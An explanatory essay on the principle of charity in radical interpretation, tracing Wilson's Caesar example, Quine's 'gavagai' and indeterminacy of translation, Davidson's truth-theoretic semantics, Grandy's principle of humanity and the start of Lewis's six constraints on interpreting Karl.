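# The Principle of Charity and the Search for Further Constraints on Interpretation

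## The problem of interpretation and the first principles of charity, 1959–1960

The principle of charity requires an interpreter to treat a subject as largely right and rational by the interpreter's own standards. In everyday argument, it is the advice to take an opponent's words in their most sensible meaning. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of language and mind have also used it to explain what makes a person's words mean one thing and not another, and how anyone could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means from facts that can be stated without mentioning any of these. Working this out is called radical interpretation. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who gave it its best-known treatments, held that charity and the demands of rationality make it possible. Philosophers still dispute whether those demands rule out all but one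 interpretation. Lewis thought that if two conflicting interpretations ever satisfied every known requirement perfectly, there must be another requirement that nobody had yet found.

A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief or desire, directed at a way things might be; fearing that it will rain is one. A sentence's truth condition is how things must be for the sentence to be true. "The cat is on the mat" is true if the cat is on the mat, and false otherwise. Words contribute consistently to the truth conditions of the sentences they occur in, which is why, as Siantonas (2023) explains in *Knowledge and Content*, English speakers can understand sentences they have never met before. A credence is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly someone believes something, and a utility is a number that measures how much they want an outcome. A constraint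 is a condition that an interpretation must meet, exactly or approximately, to count as correct. Charity is one of several that philosophers have proposed.

### One observation, two unknowns

A hiker picks a mushroom, shows it to a local guide and asks "Toran?", a word the hiker has overheard but does not understand. The guide nods. The nod is consistent with the guide believing that the mushroom is edible, if "toran" means *edible*, or that it is poisonous, if "toran" means *poisonous*.

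A speaker accepts a sentence because of what it means and what they believe. When a guide nods at a sentence that describes a mushroom with a word the hiker doesn't know, the hiker therefore faces two unknowns, as in the equation x + y = 10. Knowing either the guide's opinion of the mushroom or the word's meaning would let the hiker work out the other, but the hiker knows neither. Seeing the guide drop the mushroom into a basket helps only if the hiker can assume that the guide wants to eat it and isn't collecting poisons.

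The same thing happens with action. Suppose that carrying an umbrella lowers someone's utility by 1 unit and getting soaked lowers it by *d* units. If they maximize expected utility, they will carry the umbrella whenever their credence in rain times *d* exceeds 1. A person with credence 0.5 for whom *d* is 4 will carry it, and so will a person with credence 0.1 for whom *d* is 20.

More observations narrow the possible interpretations, since the same words and beliefs recur, but an interpreter can still keep a wrong guess about a word by changing the beliefs they attribute to the speaker. The principle of charity constrains which beliefs they can attribute. If a hiker knows that a mushroom is edible and assumes that the guide who calls it "toran" is right about such things, the hiker can conclude that "toran" does not mean *poisonous*.

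### Wilson's Caesar

The philosopher Neil L. Wilson named the principle in his 1959 paper "Substances without Substrata". The paper is mostly about metaphysics. Wilson wanted to do without "bare particulars", individuals considered apart from all their properties, and so he needed an account of how a name comes to stand for anything. He imagined a man called Charles who makes only five assertions containing the name "Caesar". The interpreter understands every other word Charles uses but knows no Roman history, and examines all the individuals in the universe to see which one fits the assertions. No individual fits all five. One man fits four, and the husband of Boudica, the British queen who rebelled against Rome a century after Caesar, fits one.

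| Charles's assertion | Julius Caesar | Boudica's husband |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar conquered Gaul | true | false |
| Caesar crossed the Rubicon | true | false |
| Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March | true | false |
| Caesar was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) | true | false |
| Caesar was married to Boudica | false | true |
| **True assertions** | **4** | **1** |

Wilson's rule is to choose "that individual which will make the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". The interpreter counts how many of Charles' assertions would be true if "Caesar" stood for a given individual, and chooses the individual with the highest count. That individual is Julius Caesar, so "Caesar" refers to him, and Charles has a false belief about Caesar's marriage. The rule lets a speaker be wrong about the thing a name stands for, as any sensible rule must.

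Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, argues that Wilson meant his rule to help explain how words refer to things, not just to advise someone guessing at a reference that other facts have already settled. On this reading, "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar *because* he satisfies more of the assertions that use the name than anyone else does.

The rule has an obvious gap as an answer to that question. The interpreter must already understand "conquered", "Gaul" and the other words before the counting can start, so the rule explains one word by means of many others. Siantonas also notices that the rule takes only truth into account. Charles might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, four true and four false, and then happened to forget three of the false ones. Wilson's rule would still give the same verdict, however poor Charles's grounds were for the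 sentences he remembered.

Counting is also difficult because a single opinion can add any number of truths or falsehoods to the total. Someone who thinks that John has exactly three dogs, for example, is also committed to his having more than one, more than two and fewer than four. Jackman therefore weights commitments instead of counting them. The weightier of two commitments is the one the speaker would keep if they learned that one of the two was false. Saul Kripke's objection is harder to answer. He argued that "Gödel" would still refer to the logician Gödel even if everything we believed about him were false of him and true of someone else. Jackman replies that charity applies to all of a speaker's words and commitments together, and that tests on a single name tend to mislead. This reply does not defend Wilson's rule as he stated it, because he stated it for five sentences and one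 name.

### Quine's radical translation

A year later, the Harvard philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the problem to the whole vocabulary. In *Translation and Meaning*, the second chapter of *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever studied. The linguist has no interpreter, dictionary or related language to work from, and can observe only what affects the speakers' senses and how they behave.

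A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in varied circumstances and record whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Waiting for further remarks will not test it very well. Suppose the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Because people volunteer one remark at a time, the linguist will never hear two of these sentences on the same occasion, and so will not learn that a speaker who said "Rabbit" would also have accepted "Animal".

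The linguist must recognise assent and dissent, and gestures are an unsafe guide because they differ between peoples. Suppose the usual responses are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist repeats the speaker's own remarks back to him, and if he mostly answers "Evet", then "Evet" is probably "yes". The linguist can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn, and the one the speaker takes more calmly is more likely to be "yes". If all later work goes badly, the linguist can discard the guess and start again.

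Once assent and dissent could be identified, Quine could define a stand-in for meaning in terms of behaviour alone. The affirmative *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, is the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation belongs to this class if the speaker would dissent after some other stimulation and then switch to assent after receiving this one. This change of verdict is required because a speaker may assent all day to a sentence about someone being away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in front of him. The negative stimulus meaning is defined in the same way, with assent and dissent exchanged, and the two together make up the stimulus meaning. By stimulations Quine meant things such as patterns of light on the eye, so a convincing fake rabbit produces the same stimulation as a real one and would prompt the same answer.

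"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" now count as matching if they have roughly the same stimulus meaning. The match is only rough because speakers' beliefs again affect what they assent to. Quine imagined a local fly that stays near rabbits. Speakers who know about the fly will assent to "Gavagai?" on seeing it near a vague movement in the grass, but the linguist, who has never heard of it, would not assent to "Rabbit?". The linguist can filter out one person's private information by asking other people at other times. But when the whole community shares the information, Quine thought no experiment could separate what "Gavagai" means from what everyone there happens to know about rabbits, and that no such distinction existed.

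This affects some sentences less than others. Quine used the term *observation sentences* for those whose stimulus meaning hardly varies from one speaker to the next. "Red" comes close to this ideal, and "Rabbit" is a little further off. "Bachelor" is far from it, since which faces prompt assent to it depends on whom the speaker knows. Translation starts with observation sentences, and Quine allowed that the linguist's guesses about them are ordinary hypotheses that can be right or wrong.

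### What "gavagai" refers to

Matching whole sentences does not settle what the word inside them refers to. "Gavagai" might refer to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief temporal stages of rabbits, since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. It might also name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the universal, rabbithood, that is present wherever there is a rabbit. All five readings have the same stimulus meaning. Pointing cannot distinguish them, because pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at a part and a stage of it.

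The natural reply is to ask. The linguist points to the ear and then to the foot, and says "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" If the answer is "Evet", then "gavagai" must mean the whole animal, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But this assumes that the linguist has correctly translated the words for "is the same as". If they mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker will also say "Evet", and "gavagai" can go on meaning a rabbit part. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, lists Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor among the philosophers who have tried to strengthen the reply, and Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard among those who think that a further adjustment elsewhere will always defeat it. (Hilary Putnam later found a general recipe for such reinterpretations.)

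To get beyond observation sentences, the linguist must cut the stream of speech into words and pair them with English ones. Quine called these pairings *analytical hypotheses*. His larger claim was that different sets of them could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He offered no worked example of two complete rival manuals. Making even one is a vast labour, and he thought it enough to reflect on how little the sentences that can be translated on independent evidence determine the translation of the rest. The lack of an example is a weak point, because the rabbit readings show how a rival translation of a word might survive, but not that two whole manuals could disagree over which sentences are true.

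### Charity as a check on the translator

Quine cited Wilson's principle in a footnote, but he used charity more sparingly. His maxim was that when a translation makes people assert something startlingly false, the translation is probably wrong, because beyond a certain point a speaker's silliness is less likely than a linguist's mistake.

Logic was his main case. An expression counts as "not" if adding it turns any short sentence that speakers assent to into one they dissent from, and vice versa. An expression counts as "and" if speakers assent to the compound exactly when they assent to each part. Suppose a traveller reports that some people accept sentences of the form "p and not p". They must then assent to both "p" and "not p" by the test for "and", and so dissent from "p" by the test for "not". They would have to assent to and dissent from the same sentence at once, so the traveller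 has mistranslated a word. We reason the same way within our own language. When a friend answers a question with "Yes and no", we take the friend to mean the question in two senses.

The maxim is looser outside logic. A translation becomes more suspect as the belief it attributes to speakers becomes stranger, but Quine would still let a linguist translate a firmly held local sentence as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", provided that avoiding that translation would make the rest of the manual much more complicated.

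Siantonas compares Quine's reasoning to David Hume's on miracles, where one chooses the less unlikely of two unlikely things, and observes that Quine asked translators to avoid extreme error, not to maximise truth. Jackman goes further and thinks Quine addressed a different question from Wilson's. Wilson's rule is about what makes a name refer, while Quine's maxim is a rule of thumb for translators. Ten years later, in *Philosophy of Logic*, Quine put the maxim as "Save the obvious", so translators should not render a sentence as "It is raining" if people will not accept it in the rain. Davidson later extended charity to all of a speaker's beliefs.

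Neither version helps with "gavagai". If a rabbit is there, an undetached rabbit part is there too, so the speaker is right on either translation. Both translations make the same number of statements true, so Wilson's count doesn't favor either. Neither makes the speaker say anything silly, so Quine's maxim doesn't rule either out.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Underdetermination means that the given facts and constraints fit several conflicting interpretations, one of which may still be correct. A detective whose evidence fits two suspects, for example, still supposes that one of them did it. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. Quine made this claim about translation, writing that once the linguist goes beyond what stimulus meaning supports, there is no longer "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

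Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had not justified the stronger claim. He argued that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, and he saw no reason to treat a theory of translation differently.

Quine's answer depends on his physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix whatever facts there are. For example, the average kinetic energy of a body's molecules fixes its temperature. If the physical facts leave a question open, then for Quine the question has no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this bears on Chomsky's objection. Rival theories of nature may fit all possible evidence, but suppose that we have settled on one of them, theory A, and take all the physical facts as given. Two translators who both accept A translate a foreigner's own theory of the world. They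 agree on every observation sentence, but one ascribes A to the foreigner and the other ascribes B, a rival that fits the same observations and that neither translator believes. According to Quine, nothing in A shows either of them to be mistaken. The evidence underdetermines physics, but translation remains open even after physics has been settled, so a physicalist must conclude that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

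The argument works only if nothing in A decides between the translators. Quine thought that only speakers' dispositions to speak and act in observable circumstances were relevant to meaning. He granted that a bilingual person's brain may have one particular way of matching the two languages built into it, but another bilingual's brain could have a different one, and both people could still speak each language in exactly the same way. That settles the matter only for someone who already thinks that nothing but speech dispositions counts. A physicalist could hold that the physical facts that fix meaning also include the causes of a speaker's words, or the makeup of the things around the speaker.

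Robert Kirk makes a related objection. He argues that the story of the two translators either takes its conclusion from the "gavagai" example or fails to establish it, because agreement on observation sentences yields indeterminacy only if there are no further facts about translation. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object that if the argument works for foreign languages, it also works for our own, and then there is no fact about what I mean by "rabbit" either, though I seem to know perfectly well what I mean.

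Working linguists assume that a short common word is more likely to stand for a conspicuous whole, such as a rabbit, than for a part or a stage of it. Quine accepted this as a working habit but denied that it was a law about how people speak. Anyone who thinks that "gavagai" really means *rabbit* has to explain why some preference of this kind is more than a convenience for the translator.

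## Davidson's radical interpretation, 1967–1974

Quine's linguist produces a translation manual, which pairs foreign sentences with English ones. Rawling points out that someone might know that a French sentence translates a German one without understanding either. Davidson wanted a theory that would let anyone who knew it understand the speaker, so he replaced the manual with a theory that states, in the interpreter's own language, the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true.

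### Truth conditions from words

In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) started from the fact that people who have learned a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules can understand endlessly many sentences. A theory of meaning ought to show how the meaning of each sentence depends on its words. The obvious way to do this is to assign every word an object as its meaning, but Davidson argued that such objects are idle. Take "the father of Annette", "the father of the father of Annette", and so on. Two rules settle what all of these expressions refer to:

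- "Annette" refers to Annette.
- "The father of", placed before any expression on this list, refers to the father of the person that expression refers to.

Neither rule mentions an object that "the father of" stands for, yet together they cover an infinite list.

Davidson wanted rules of this kind for sentences. Rules that led to "'Schnee ist weiss' means that snow is white" would rely on the phrase "means that", which is as much in need of explanation as meaning itself. So he borrowed from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for the artificial languages of logic. A definition of Tarski's kind yields, for every sentence of the language, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*". Philosophers call these statements T-sentences. A tiny truth theory for German might have three axioms:

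1. "Schnee" refers to snow.
2. A thing satisfies "ist weiss" (the phrase is true of it) if and only if the thing is white.
3. A name followed by such a phrase makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named satisfies the phrase.

The third axiom implies that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if whatever "Schnee" refers to satisfies "ist weiss". By the first axiom, "Schnee" refers to snow, and by the second, snow satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if snow is white. Hence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If we add an axiom that two sentences joined by "und" form a true sentence if and only if both are true, the theory covers infinitely many sentences.

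Ordinary logic would also let us derive that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white and it is either raining or not raining. To exclude such T-sentences, theorists specify a method of using the axioms to derive one T-sentence for each sentence. The philosopher Robert Williams calls a derivation by this method *canonical*.

The truth of many sentences depends on who says them and when, so Davidson made truth relative to a speaker and a time. "I am tired", as spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if that person is tired at that time. His proposal was a plan for a theory of meaning, with much of the work still to be done. He had no account yet of adverbs, of sentences about belief, or of "good" in "a good actress", which does not mean someone who is good and an actress. He admitted in a note that he knew of no theory that could handle "Snow is white" and all related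 sentences, because "snow" names a stuff and not a countable thing.

### Snow and grass

Tarski had required that the right-hand side of each T-sentence translate the sentence on the left. Davidson could not require this, since he was using truth to explain meaning and translation presupposes meaning. In 1973 he asked only that the T-sentences be true. The trouble is that this one is true as well:

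> "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

"If and only if" requires only that the two sides be both true or both false, and here both are true.

Davidson's first answer was that a theory must give correct results for every sentence on the basis of its structure. Suppose we derive "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" by letting "snow" refer to grass and "is white" apply to green things. The same axioms wrongly imply that "Snow is frozen water" is true if and only if grass is frozen water, and that "That is snow" is true whenever the speaker points at a lawn. Davidson went further and held that a theory that somehow yielded the snow-and-grass sentence, yet still paired truths with truths and falsehoods with falsehoods throughout, would miss nothing essential to meaning.

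That claim is too strong. Under one possible truth theory, a thing satisfies "is white" if and only if it is white and grass is green. Since grass is green, the added condition never changes a truth value, and every T-sentence stays true, even for sentences about things the speaker points at. But the theory still misinterprets someone who calls a wall white, because that person isn't talking about grass.

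The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a stronger requirement that Davidson later drew on. T-sentences must be laws, so they must also hold in circumstances that never arise. If a drought had turned all the world's grass brown, a German speaker's "Schnee ist weiss" would still have been true as long as snow was white. The theory with the remark about grass gives the wrong result for that case, so we can reject it. But this requirement does not rule out additions that could not have been false. For example, a theory on which a thing satisfies "is white" if and only if it is white and 2 + 2 = 4 has T-sentences that hold in every possible circumstance. An interpreter can still reject this theory as needlessly complicated, but only by making simplicity one of the constraints.

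### Interpreting "Es regnet"

To construct a truth theory for an unknown language, an interpreter needs evidence that does not already include what the sentences mean. Davidson chose the attitude of *holding true*, which is taking a sentence to be true, whatever it means. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what the sentence means. This goes slightly beyond Quine's evidence, since holding true is an attitude rather than just behaviour, but the interpreter does not learn from it what the speaker believes about anything except the sentence. (Davidson later started from which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, and used decision theory to work out the rest.) Davidson also related sentences to things in the world, such as rain and rabbits, whereas Quine had related them to patterns of light on the eye.

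Suppose an interpreter who knows no German hears someone say "Es regnet" during a shower. After watching this speaker and others in many kinds of weather, the interpreter arrives at a generalisation:

> German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.

This does not yet settle what the sentence means, because the interpreter faces the hiker's two unknowns again. Davidson called holding true a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief. The generalisation fits "Es regnet" meaning that it is raining, if speakers notice rain. It also fits the sentence meaning that the weather is dry, if speakers think it is dry whenever it rains. The interpreter now applies the principle of charity and assumes that people are mostly right about the weather around them. That settles the belief, and the interpreter can write down a provisional T-sentence:

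> "Es regnet", as spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time.

The step from evidence to theory changes only "hold true" to "true", and charity permits that change. In 1967 Davidson had the interpreter pair, as far as possible, sentences that the speaker holds true with sentences that the interpreter holds true. The match need not be perfect. Somebody indoors may say "Es regnet" because a garden sprinkler is hitting the window. Davidson called the remaining mismatches "the margin for error (foreign or domestic)", since the mistake may be the speaker's or the interpreter's.

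The T-sentence is provisional because the same showers would fit other readings, such as "The streets are getting wet". A burst water main would help to rule that reading out, since it wets the streets without rain. Other sentences containing the same words would also help. If "regnet" meant that streets were getting wet, people who hold true "Auf dem Meer regnet es" ("It is raining at sea") would have to believe that there are streets at sea. Similarly, the interpreter can tell that "Schnee" means snow rather than grass because people hold "Das ist Schnee" true when they point at snow and not when they point at lawns. The interpreter keeps adjusting the axioms for single words until the T-sentences for all the sentences together fit the evidence as well as possible.

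### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson's principle of charity has two parts. *Coherence* requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely logical and consistent. *Correspondence* requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely right about the world, especially about what is happening nearby.

The interpreter relied on correspondence to work out what "Es regnet" means, and coherence alone would not have been enough. If an interpreter took every German word for rain to mean snow and every word for snow to mean rain, the speakers' inferences would remain as logical as before, because the swap is the same everywhere. But on this interpretation, the speakers would repeatedly say it was snowing during warm rain showers.

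Coherence matters when the interpreter can't check what a speaker says against their surroundings. Suppose a speaker is talking about three relatives the interpreter has never met. As the interpreter understands her, she believes that her brother is older than her sister and that her sister is older than her cousin, but when asked who is oldest, she names the cousin. The interpreter can suspect that "older" is the wrong translation without knowing anyone's age. Davidson thought that logic also helps the interpreter work out the structure of a language, since words like "and" and "not" can be recognized by the patterns of inference they appear in.

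These two parts can conflict. One interpretation might attribute one contradiction to a speaker and no errors about her surroundings, while another might attribute no contradictions and three such errors. Davidson had no way to weigh contradictions against errors. He wrote in 1967 that no single principle of best charity emerges and that "the constraints therefore determine no single theory".

### Why charity is not a kindness

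Rawling describes the word "charity" as a deliberate misnomer. Everyday charity means choosing to give people the benefit of the doubt, but Davidson held that an interpreter has no choice about it.

Davidson's argument starts from the interpreter's evidence, which relates sentences to the circumstances in which people hold them true. Without some assumption about what people believe in those circumstances, the evidence is compatible with any meanings. So the interpreter has to assume that speakers' beliefs are connected with the world around them. An interpretation that made most of their remarks about their surroundings false, without explaining why, would break that connection and leave the interpreter no basis for assigning meanings. Similarly, if somebody's sounds showed no consistency, there would be no pattern to interpret and no reason to regard the sounds as speech. Davidson concluded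 that being largely rational and right is part of what it takes to have beliefs and a language, rather than a further fact that an interpreter discovers about speakers.

The argument shows that an interpreter must assume something about people's beliefs, but not that the interpreter must assume they are true. An interpreter could assume that people are always wrong about whether it is raining, and read "Es regnet" as "It is not raining". That rule connects beliefs with the weather as tightly as charity does. It seems less plausible given how people act, since those who hold "Es regnet" true put up umbrellas and bring in the washing. But the interpreter could reverse their desires too, and suppose that they want wet washing. Davidson's best reply appeals to what makes a state a belief about rain. If rain causes the state, and the state leads people who like to stay dry to put up umbrellas,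 we have every reason to call it the belief that it is raining and no reason to call it the belief that it is not raining.

This reply is convincing for beliefs about rain and rabbits, but much less so for beliefs about theology or the causes of disease, where whole communities can be wrong and we can still understand them. Davidson allowed for this, since an interpreter can more easily explain an error when the sentence is less directly tied to the world. So the argument supports requiring that people be mostly right about their ordinary surroundings, but not choosing the interpretation that yields the most true beliefs.

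There is also a gap between what an interpreter must assume and what is so. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, raises this worry about arguments of this general form: even if radical interpreters have to see things in a certain way, it does not follow that things are that way. Davidson closed the gap by maintaining that the facts about meaning go no further than what a radical interpreter with all the evidence could recover, because meaning is essentially public. (He went on to argue that most of anyone's beliefs must be true.)

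Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who wrote a long critical study of Davidson in 2005, could not reconstruct a persuasive argument for that claim. Gross defends Davidson against some of their objections but suggests that psycholinguistics and the neuroscience of language may supply evidence about meaning that no radical interpreter has. If so, an interpreter who starts from scratch may need charity even though it need not be what makes an interpretation correct.

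### Grandy's principle of humanity

In 1967 Davidson told interpreters to maximise agreement between themselves and the speaker. An interpreter who followed this advice literally would credit speakers with truths they could not know. Suppose a conjuror puts a coin under the left-hand cup while a spectator watches, then secretly moves it to the right-hand cup. An interpreter standing behind the conjuror sees the switch. The spectator says that the coin is "dask". The interpreter knows that "dask" means either *left* or *right*, but has no evidence yet to tell which.

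The spectator has said something true, and agrees with the interpreter, if "dask" means *right* but not if it means *left*. An interpreter who maximises agreement must therefore choose *right*, which is plainly the wrong choice because the spectator could have known where the coin was only by a lucky guess.

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) to repair the principle of charity. It requires the interpreter to give a subject the attitudes that the interpreter would have had in the subject's circumstances, including mistaken ones. An interpreter in the spectator's seat would have believed that the coin was on the left, so "dask" means *left* and the spectator has made an understandable mistake. The two principles give the same interpretation of "Es regnet", because someone standing in the rain would normally notice it.

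Davidson's more careful statements come close to Grandy's principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls talk of maximising agreement misleading, and describes the interpreter as imagining being in the speaker's position and attributing to the speaker whatever the interpreter would believe there. That version of charity also yields *left*. Wilson's rule, which counts only true statements, would still favour *right*.

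The principle of humanity raises its own problem of how much to count as part of a speaker's circumstances. Suppose a stair creaks at night in the house where the speaker grew up among people who believe in ghosts. An interpreter who imagines only standing in the same hallway will attribute a belief about old timber, while one who also imagines having had the same upbringing may attribute a belief about a ghost, which seems better. But to do this, the interpreter must know what the speaker's family taught, which requires having already interpreted much of their language. The principle works best with eyesight and position, as in the case of the coin, because an interpreter can establish those without knowing what anybody thinks.

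### "Rome" and the emerald

Davidson agreed with Quine that the evidence and the constraints would never single out one interpretation, and that no further facts would decide between those that remained. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this in two different ways, with examples from an essay he published in 1997.

One concerns reference. An ordinary theory has the axioms that "Rome" refers to Rome and that a thing satisfies "is a city in Italy" if and only if it is a city in Italy. A rival theory has these:

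- "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome.
- A thing satisfies "is a city in Italy" if and only if it is an area 100 miles south of a city in Italy.

On the rival theory, "Rome is a city in Italy" is true if and only if an Italian city lies 100 miles north of the area that "Rome" refers to. That holds exactly when Rome is a city in Italy. If the theory shifts "Paris" in the same way, "Paris is a city in Italy" stays false. A shift of 200 miles would work equally well. Because the changes to names and predicates cancel out, every sentence keeps its truth value, so the principle of charity gives no reason to prefer either theory. An interpreter may use either one but must use the same one throughout a sentence.

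The other illustration is about belief. Suppose a speaker often says "blue" where most people would say "green", and calls an emerald blue. Her interpreter can decide that she means something different by the word or that she is mistaken.

| | "Blue" means green | "Blue" means blue |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes about the emerald | It is green | It is blue |
| "That emerald is blue" | true | false |

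Davidson held that nothing in the world makes one of these readings right and the other wrong. In practice, further evidence would often help decide between them. If she also calls grass and limes blue, the odd meaning looks more likely. If emeralds are the only green things she calls blue, the odd belief looks more likely. His claim must therefore be that in some cases both readings fit all such evidence equally well.

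Gross's version makes this easier to believe. A speaker applies "green" to something that the interpreter would call blue. Either she has misjudged its colour, or her word "green" covers a few shades that the interpreter would call blue. Asking her will not help. She may say "By 'green' I mean green", and the interpreter can agree on either reading, since the second "green" is as open to interpretation as the first.

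Wilson's rule would break the tie in favour of the reading on which she speaks truly. Davidson does not apply such a rule, because his interpreter aims to make the speaker intelligible and may attribute a false belief to her where that makes better sense of her. Attributing a slightly unusual meaning can make as much sense of her as attributing a slightly mistaken belief. The tie depends on how loosely Davidson stated charity, so a more exact constraint might remove it.

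### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Quine concluded from indeterminacy that there is no fact of the matter about what people mean. Davidson thought indeterminacy was harmless. Fahrenheit and Celsius give the same temperature in different numbers, and our choice between them doesn't imply that objects have no temperature. Likewise, on Davidson's view, all acceptable interpretations of a speaker describe the same pattern in her words and actions, and meaning is what those interpretations have in common.

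The comparison suits "Rome" quite well. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, and we convert one theory of "Rome" to the other by shifting everything 100 miles south. Neither conversion turns a truth into a falsehood. For example, "The water is at 100 °C" and "The water is at 212 °F" are true or false together.

The two readings of the emerald speaker disagree in truth value. On one, what she said is true if and only if the emerald is green, and on the other, it is true if and only if the emerald is blue. If both T-sentences were correct, the emerald would be green if and only if it were blue, which is false. Davidson credited an objection of this form to the philosopher Ian Hacking. According to Gross, Davidson replied that a truth theory is always a theory for some language, and that we can take one utterance to belong to several languages if we adjust the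 rest of our account of the speaker. "That emerald is blue" is then true in one language and false in another, just as "It is 100 degrees outside" may be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit.

Lepore and Ludwig object that the speaker's language would then be identical to two different languages. Gross answers that Davidson can deny there is any such thing as *the* language she speaks, and that someone who accepts indeterminacy should deny it.

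This avoids the contradiction, but it does not restore the comparison with temperature scales. Once we convert 100 °C into 212 °F, no disagreement about the temperature is left, because no question about how hot the water is has opposite answers on the two scales. But even after we specify a language for each reading of the emerald speaker, she is mistaken about the stone's colour on one reading and not on the other. The interpreter states both readings in the same words and means the same thing by "green" and "blue" each time.

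Rawling asks what stays the same across interpretations. When we change from feet to metres, we still measure the same objects, and whatever was longer is still longer. Davidson cannot say that interpretations measure the same beliefs, because the belief that the emerald is green and the belief that it is blue are different beliefs. The beliefs on two interpretations may not even match one to one. On one interpretation a hand movement might be a signal, with a whole set of beliefs and intentions behind it, and on another it might be someone scratching an itch. Rawling answers that only dispositions to behave stay the same. An interpreter who thinks a speaker has the colour wrong and one who thinks she has it right would agree on which sounds she will make when she sees an emerald, but not on what she believes about it.

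## Lewis's six constraints and his credo, 1974

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, instead imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else about him in particular, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis laid the problem out like an exercise in algebra, with one known quantity and three unknowns:

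- **P**: the physical facts about Karl.
- **Ao**: Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in our language.
- **Ak**: Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed in his own language.
- **M**: the meanings of Karl's expressions. These are mainly the truth conditions of his sentences, but M also includes a grammar and meanings for the words.

P covers every particle in Karl's body, the light and sound that reach him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. If astral bodies exist, P covers their physics too. Lewis thus dropped Quine's restriction to dispositions to speak and act.

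Ao and Ak give us different information until we know what Karl's sentences mean. Lewis's example is the Pig Latin sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay". We might know that Karl believes that snow is white without knowing whether this sentence expresses one of his beliefs, or know that it does without knowing that he believes that snow is white. Karl's beliefs and desires come in degrees and change over time. The zero and the unit for measuring desire are arbitrary, so doubling all of Karl's utilities doesn't produce a rival interpretation.

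Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out. He sometimes wrote of a mighty knower who works out Karl's mind from P, but only to dramatise the question. Gross had raised a difficulty for Davidson, that what interpreters have to assume about people may not be true of them. Lewis avoids this difficulty because he meant his principles to state what it is to have beliefs, whether or not anyone is interpreting.

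He did need one assumption, which he called a minimal materialism, on which two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. This does not imply that every question about Karl has an answer. If P leaves open whether Karl wants to be famous, it is equally open for his double.

### Where the principles come from

The constraints that lead from P to the rest are the main principles of what Lewis called our general theory of persons, our shared understanding of how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. He thought this theory was partly a definition, by which something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the principles. It was also, in his view, partly a claim about the world, that nearly every human being has such a system.

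Lewis listed six principles. He warned that some might be redundant and that he might have missed important ones.

### Charity and Rationalization

The Principle of Charity requires Ao to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. We have to judge this by our own standards, since, as Lewis remarked, going by an opinion we don't hold would hardly be better.

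Lewis's version of the principle compares how Karl and we came by our beliefs and desires, whereas a crude version would simply give Karl ours. There must be a single inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to beliefs) that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs attributed to him in Ao. There must also be a single system of basic values that would lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his.

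Suppose the shared method is Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* of *n* berries have made someone ill, the rule sets their credence that the next one will do so at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose also that everyone values the taste of a berry at 1 and an illness at −3.

| | Berries eaten | Illnesses | Credence that the next causes illness | Expected utility of eating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 |
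| Karl | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 |

If leaving the berry has a utility of 0, we want to eat it and Karl wants to leave it. This interpretation of Karl is perfectly charitable, even though it gives him a different belief about the berries and a different desire from ours. The crude version of charity would have given him our desire to eat the berries, even though they poisoned him all three times he ate them.

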